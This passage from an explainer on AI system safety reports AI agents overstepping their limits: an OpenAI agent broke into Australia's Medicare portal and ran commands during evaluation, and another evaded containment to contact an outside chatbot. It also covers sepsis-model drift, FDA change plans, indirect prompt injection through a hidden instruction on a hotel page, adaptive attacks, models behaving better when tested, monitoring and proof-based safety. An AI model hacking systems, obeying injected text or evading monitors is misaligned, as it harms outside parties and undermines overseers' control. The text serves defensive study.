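When a model moves to another hospital, the patients can be different. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Local tuning reduces this distribution shift, but local tests are still needed. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14 for the second version, the model would have missed many more cases.

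The alerts can also change the data used to judge them. Suppose prompt treatment on the invented ward stops six of the 16 correctly flagged patients from developing sepsis. The records now contain 10 true alerts and 104 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls from 14% to 9% because the system worked. A model retrained on these records would learn to rate such patients as low-risk.

Alerts can also make the positive predictive value look too high. Many definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if staff have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If alerts prompt those orders for 10 patients whose organ problems have another cause, the records show 26 true alerts, and the positive predictive value appears to be 23%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which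 is somewhat reassuring, but they say the problem has no standard solution.

Drift monitoring means tracking a model's inputs and performance over time to detect such changes. A hospital can check within a day whether blood results are missing or the number of alerts has jumped. Checking accuracy takes longer, because staff have to wait for enough diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for about five and a half months and found no drift. They had roughly 240 sepsis cases a week, but their two smallest hospitals had only 102 in the whole period. With 102 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so a small hospital could miss a serious decline for months.

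### Updates and change control plans

An update can improve a model's average performance without improving it on the cases where help is most needed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of a mammography AI, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. The update therefore flagged more of the cancers that radiologists had found without it, but not more of those they had missed.

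In the braking example, engineers could recheck only the component they had changed, as long as it still met its contract. That is harder here because radiologists may respond differently to the new scores, and no contract specifies their behaviour. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women after every update is unrealistic.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission for a significant change to a device. Since 2022 the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer gets certain future changes authorised in advance. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

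1. **A description of the changes.** The developer lists specific modifications, such as retraining on new data, that keep the device within its intended use.
2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers how the developer will collect data and keep test data separate, retrain the model, and evaluate it against acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. It also covers how the developer will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.
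3. **An impact assessment.** The developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining only if, with the number of alerts unchanged, sensitivity does not fall at any hospital. If it fell at one hospital, the developer could not release the update under the plan, even if average sensitivity improved.

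Critics objected to the emphasis on planning when the FDA first proposed the idea in 2019. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should prioritize continuous risk monitoring, because small changes in a model or its data can have effects that nobody planned for. In *The Need for a System View to Regulate Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Software as Medical Device* (2020), the same group argued that regulators should assess the software together with its users and setting. The later guidance addresses part of the first objection by including monitoring. The second still applies, since a developer can meet numerical acceptance criteria on stored data without observing any clinician use the update. Freezing every model is also risky, because an unchanged model becomes outdated as patients and treatments change.

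A plan also covers only products that go through the FDA. In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, which implies that Epic's model had reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance. Even for a cleared product, the plan governs only changes the developer makes. If a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, or its nurses start to ignore the alerts, the system's performance can change without any update, and only the hospital's own monitoring is likely to detect the change.

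## Language-model agents: when tools and the open internet are part of the system

A sepsis model can only advise, because a nurse or doctor decides what to do. A language-model agent itself sends requests to websites, edits files or makes payments, then reads the results and chooses its next action. A response that is harmless as advice can have serious consequences when it directly starts a payment or changes a database (Gopinath, 2026, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*), so the same model can be safe in one system and dangerous in another.

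### The parts of an agent

Take an agent that books business travel. It has six main parts:

- **The model** reads text and writes text, including requests to use a tool.
- **The instructions** come from the developer and the user, such as "find the cheapest direct flight on Tuesday".
- **The memory** holds earlier steps and any notes the agent keeps between tasks.
- **The tools** include a browser, a calendar and a booking service.
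- **The permissions** determine which accounts, sites and files the tools can reach.
- **The surrounding software** passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, retries after errors and decides when to stop.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) reports that practitioners call the apparatus around the model its harness. In the notation of the braking car, the model is *f*, the harness is *c*, and *g* describes how websites, files and people respond. But an agent usually sees its own earlier steps as well as the latest result, so if it misreads a date in step 3, the mistake may still be in its input at step 40. The disturbances *wₜ* are also worse than a slippery road, because they include text that people have written to mislead the agent.

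An agent's test score depends on the whole system, including the model, its tools and the software that runs it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do with suitable software. Neither score predicts how Astra would perform in a travel company's own setup, with different tools and a limit on retries.

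Grosvenor and colleagues report an even larger difference for GURU, their company's system for running engineering software. On aircraft shapes new to the system, their workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that converged (settled on a solution) from under 1% to 74%. Success at operating a graphics program rose from 55% to 75% when they added a searchable knowledge store and specialised the model for its roles. These are a developer's results for its own product, and a simulation can converge on a wrong answer. Even so, they show that knowing which model a system uses is a poor guide to how well the system performs.

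An evaluation report has to record the instructions, tools, permissions and retry limits along with the model's version. If a company changes any of them after the test, it is using a different system from the one that was tested.

### One run or every run

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. Over *k* runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

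*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

and the chance that all of them succeed is

*pᵏ*

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability *p* = 0.9, then over eight independent runs the chance of at least one success is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed is 43%. The first figure suits a search for a mathematical proof, where a proof checker can pick out the one good attempt. The second is more relevant for an agent that handles refunds, since eight customers with the same request all expect the right answer.

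Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the second measure in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all successes:

*C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%. Raising the measured 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. The 20% is a crude estimate for a single task, but the formula is right on average over many tasks, whereas the simpler calculation comes out too high.

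The average success rate also does not show how failures are spread across tasks. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both score 90% on single runs, but the first succeeds in all eight of eight runs on only 43% of tasks, compared with 90% for the second. The second agent is easier to manage, because its operators can learn which tasks to give to a person. GURU's 74% comes from one attempt at each of 100 cases, so it cannot show which kind of agent GURU resembles.

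Errors also accumulate within a run. If a task takes 50 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes all 50 without a mistake only 61% of the time. An agent will do better than this if it corrects its mistakes, and worse if early mistakes cause later ones. The risk of damage accumulates in the same way. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing damage, the chance of damage over 1,000 actions is about 10%.

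OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained for long tasks. It explains that the persistence of such models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Use by a limited group of staff exposed the company to new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

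### Checking what the agent has done

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it has completed a task, because it can write "I have changed your flight" even when the booking service has rejected the request. *τ-bench* therefore compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. After a flight change, the old booking should be gone, the new one present, and all others unchanged. This comparison gives testers an oracle, so they don't have to prescribe each step.

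A check on the final state can still miss harm along the way. An agent that looked through other passengers' records before changing the right booking would leave the same database as one that did not. Testers need to write some requirements about every step, as in the closed-loop property for the braking car:

*the final state is in the goal set, and no state or action along the way is forbidden*

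Checking the first half requires a snapshot at the end, and checking the second requires a complete log. Both are practical in a simulated shop, where the testers control the database. On the open internet, they control only the agent's side and may not know what a request did to someone else's server.

### Text written to mislead

An AI travel agent that compares hotels has to read their web pages. One page might include an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to send the traveller's itinerary to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the page as text in the same input, so it may follow the instruction on the page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

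*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for prompt injection by planting malicious instructions in the emails, files and web content that agents read during ordinary tasks. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack present, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Testers need all three figures because an agent that refuses to read anything would have an attack success rate of zero but couldn't complete the user's tasks.

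Suppose testers plant hostile text in 1,000 pages and the agent ignores it every time. By the formula for passed tests, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for pages like those. An attacker can search for a page that defeats the agent and then use it repeatedly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

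Models have improved since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get around a model's safeguards), including over longer sequences of actions. Greater robustness makes attacks harder but does not set an upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. If they behave better when they suspect this, good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

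### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, on research questions that required the internet. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models "are supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics".

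The agent struggled to find the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based largely on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then ran commands, read internal files and wrote its own files.

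According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this is the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records. In an email of 10 September, it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement of 28 September includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

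Several assumptions failed. OpenAI expected the model to use only published statistics, but no control stopped it when it went further. An automatic check that compared its answer with the correct figure could not have distinguished an honest search from a break-in. The portal, which was treated as a harmless source of reference material, had a weakness that ordinary visitors had no reason to look for, and the agent kept trying until it found it. The most important failed assumption was that an internal evaluation affects nobody outside the company. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

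Monitoring did not make up for these failures. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after a separate incident in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia a month later, at an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message about 36 hours after that.

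OpenAI has since introduced controls that block live internet access and has widened its monitoring. Blocking access protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. If the agent practises on stored pages, engineers have to show that these behave enough like live websites, including broken, misleading or badly protected ones. A simulated portal without a security flaw would not have revealed what this agent does when it finds one.

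### What ordinary code can check

Nobody can prove that a large language model will always choose a sensible action, but engineers can put ordinary software between the model and its tools and prove properties of that software. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach in their October 2026 agenda for systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents. They would use the model as an assistant and have separate software check its outputs wherever someone can define "correct" precisely. They write about vehicles, drones and robots, but the approach also suits a software agent that books travel.

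Suppose the agent may spend at most *B* pounds in total. Writing this limit in the model's instructions makes a breach less likely. A stronger method is to send every payment through a small program that knows the amount already spent, *S*, and allows a payment *p* only if

*S + p ≤ B*

After an allowed payment, the new total is *S + p*, which is no more than *B*. A refused payment leaves the total unchanged. So a total that starts within the limit stays within it after any number of steps. The proof does not depend on the model's behavior, so it holds even if the model has read a hostile web page. Grosvenor and colleagues describe this kind of control as "a check that can refuse an action", as opposed to an instruction to be careful.

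The proof holds only if all payments pass through the program, the hotel charges the amount in the request, and the program deals with one payment at a time. Suppose the company has spent £200 of a £500 budget and two agents each ask for £200 at the same moment. If the program handles the requests simultaneously, both may pass the check and take the total to £600.

Gopinath treats such combinations generally. Each component must maintain its own conditions and votes on any proposed change. The component above it also checks conditions that involve several parts, such as the shared budget, and the change takes effect only if every check succeeds. Gopinath proves that if each level maintains its conditions, the whole hierarchy meets its specification, and a version of the proof has been checked in Lean. The proof covers only the mathematical construction, so engineers would still have to show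 that their software and its effects on the outside world match it.

A set of checks also has to let useful work through. Gopinath writes this as two limits on the set of behaviours that a system can produce:

*L(required) ⊆ L(system) ⊆ L(permitted)*

If every request from a travel-booking agent is refused, the agent satisfies the right-hand side (safety) but not the left (completing the task). Most safety rules cover only the right-hand side, which is why some of the TaxiNet shields left the aircraft stuck.

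Tool interfaces also need precise definitions. Zheng and colleagues want each interface to specify its units, its source, how long the information stays valid and how it reports unknown values. If a flight search returns an empty list both when there are no flights and when the connection has failed, the agent may tell the traveller that no flights exist. Ordinary code can require a separate error value for a failed connection and reject a price without a currency.

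An agent can still book the wrong day within its budget. A more awkward problem is that some important rules depend on facts that a program cannot determine from a request. In its review, OpenAI found two other Australian cases that illustrate this, both described by Gibson. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplies credentials to any browser that uses it, and an agent's requests through the tool returned internal settings and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's policies.

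A rule against using credentials the user had not provided would have stopped the Victorian queries, but it would also have prevented normal use of the New South Wales tool. A list of approved websites might not have protected the Medicare portal, because whoever compiled the list for this task would have had good reason to include the portal. Blocking the internet is easy to specify and enforce, but a deployed agent cannot do online research without it.

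The open problems Zheng and colleagues list include writing specifications, judging whether a simplified description of the world is faithful enough, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping an approval valid as the system changes. Language models can help with specifications by drafting rules from ordinary documents. The drafts then need to be checked, for example to confirm that the rules do not contradict each other, trace back to real requirements and agree with how the system behaves.

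### OpenAI's safety cases

Developers of the most capable models have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties a safety case to the specific setting where the system will operate. For an agent, that setting has to include its tools and permissions, so an argument about a model in an isolated test environment does not cover the same model with access to company email.

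In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further training of frontier models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI considers it hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can appear at each new level of capability.

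OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI divides a model's life into stages that rely on different safeguards:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
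| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many users, tasks and environments | The same training and filters, with investigation afterwards |

Before a model moves to the next stage, a review covers both the model and the safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

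The argument therefore changes with the setting. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so the argument relies on restricting the model's permissions, running it in a separate virtual machine and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet. To test these measures, OpenAI has teams of its own strongest models try to break out. Once staff use the model for real work, containment can offer much less protection, and the argument has to rely more on evidence about the model's behaviour.

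Some of that evidence comes from replaying recorded sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, with the new model. As with a replayed drive, the recorded responses stop being reliable once the new model takes a different action.

On 20 September, during a training task, an agent used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Containment failed, but a monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a useful improvement, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

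Several safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons, but a model that conceals its intentions could both pass behavioural tests and mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI partly allows for this by measuring how easy a model is to monitor, for example by checking whether it writes down an intention to cheat. To judge how much protection the safeguards provide together, an outside assessor would need the test results, the limits and the reasoning behind each decision, all of which are available to readers of SMIRK's safety case.

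### The case for guarantees

Some researchers think that evidence of this kind will never be enough for very capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to replace much of it with proof. Their approach requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. With *M* for the world model, *π* for the AI system and *φ* for the specification, the verifier might have to prove that

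*Pr(π violates φ, according to M) ≤ ε*

where *ε* is a very small number.

**The world model** has attracted the most criticism. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, so they can guarantee only the behaviour of an approximation to the physical world. For some of the most feared threats, such as an AI system that designs a dangerous virus, an adequate approximation would have to include human biology in great detail and data about its current state that nobody can collect.

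Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that the guarantee was always relative to a model, which needs to cover only the task at hand. The model can also allow for a range of outcomes rather than predict a single one, just as the closed-loop tools calculate sets of possible states. A runtime monitor can then trigger a fallback if events depart from the model.

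This answer works well for a machine with a narrow job. In the braking example, "the car slows by at least 0.9 metres per second at each step" is a small world model, and engineers can test it on a track. The answer works much less well for an agent on the internet. Under a fully cautious model, any request could have any effect on a server, so only an agent that sends nothing could be proved safe. A more useful model might include the assumption that a government statistics page can return only published tables, but an agent proved safe under that assumption could still have broken into the Medicare portal.

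A small *ε* does not protect against a wrong model. If there is a 1% chance that *M* leaves out something important, a proof with *ε* = 10⁻⁹ supports an overall limit no lower than about 1%.

A related objection to the specification is that nobody knows how to define "harm" mathematically. A proof that an agent stays within budget does not rule out that it deceives the hotel. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that not every application needs a complete theory of human values. Engineers already use voltage and frequency limits for an electricity grid, and AI systems could help draft specifications that are harder to write, for people to review. This reply is convincing for a grid but less so for a general assistant, because people want one for tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

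**The verifier** looked like the least practical part in 2024, since tools for proving properties of neural networks work only for small networks or very limited properties. Supporters answer that the AI system can write a plan or program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker can reject any invalid proof, so the verifier need not analyse the network. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, described in the section on emergency braking, are strong evidence that this can work for ordinary code. The critics' case is now much weaker on the verifier than on world models and specifications.

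An agent that keeps choosing new actions needs either a proof for each action or a gate, like the budget check, that covers them all. Someone also has to confirm that the machine is running the system the proof describes. Dickson expects this to require continual physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, suggest instead building hardware that will not run code without a valid proof, but then the inspectors would have to trust the hardware and its makers.

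### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with three strands of work. The first was to develop languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, the second was to train AI systems to use these tools, and the third was to try out the results in areas such as energy and telecommunications. The intended product was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another agent's actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them.

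In late 2025, ARIA dropped the second phase of the machine learning strand, which was meant to fund a dedicated research organisation, and widened the work on tools for modelling and proof. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that a separate effort to train specialised ones seemed less necessary. Better models can take over much of the proving, but people still have to decide what to prove and whether the world model is good enough. At the time of the change, the programme had not yet demonstrated a complete gatekeeper on a real system of the size originally planned.
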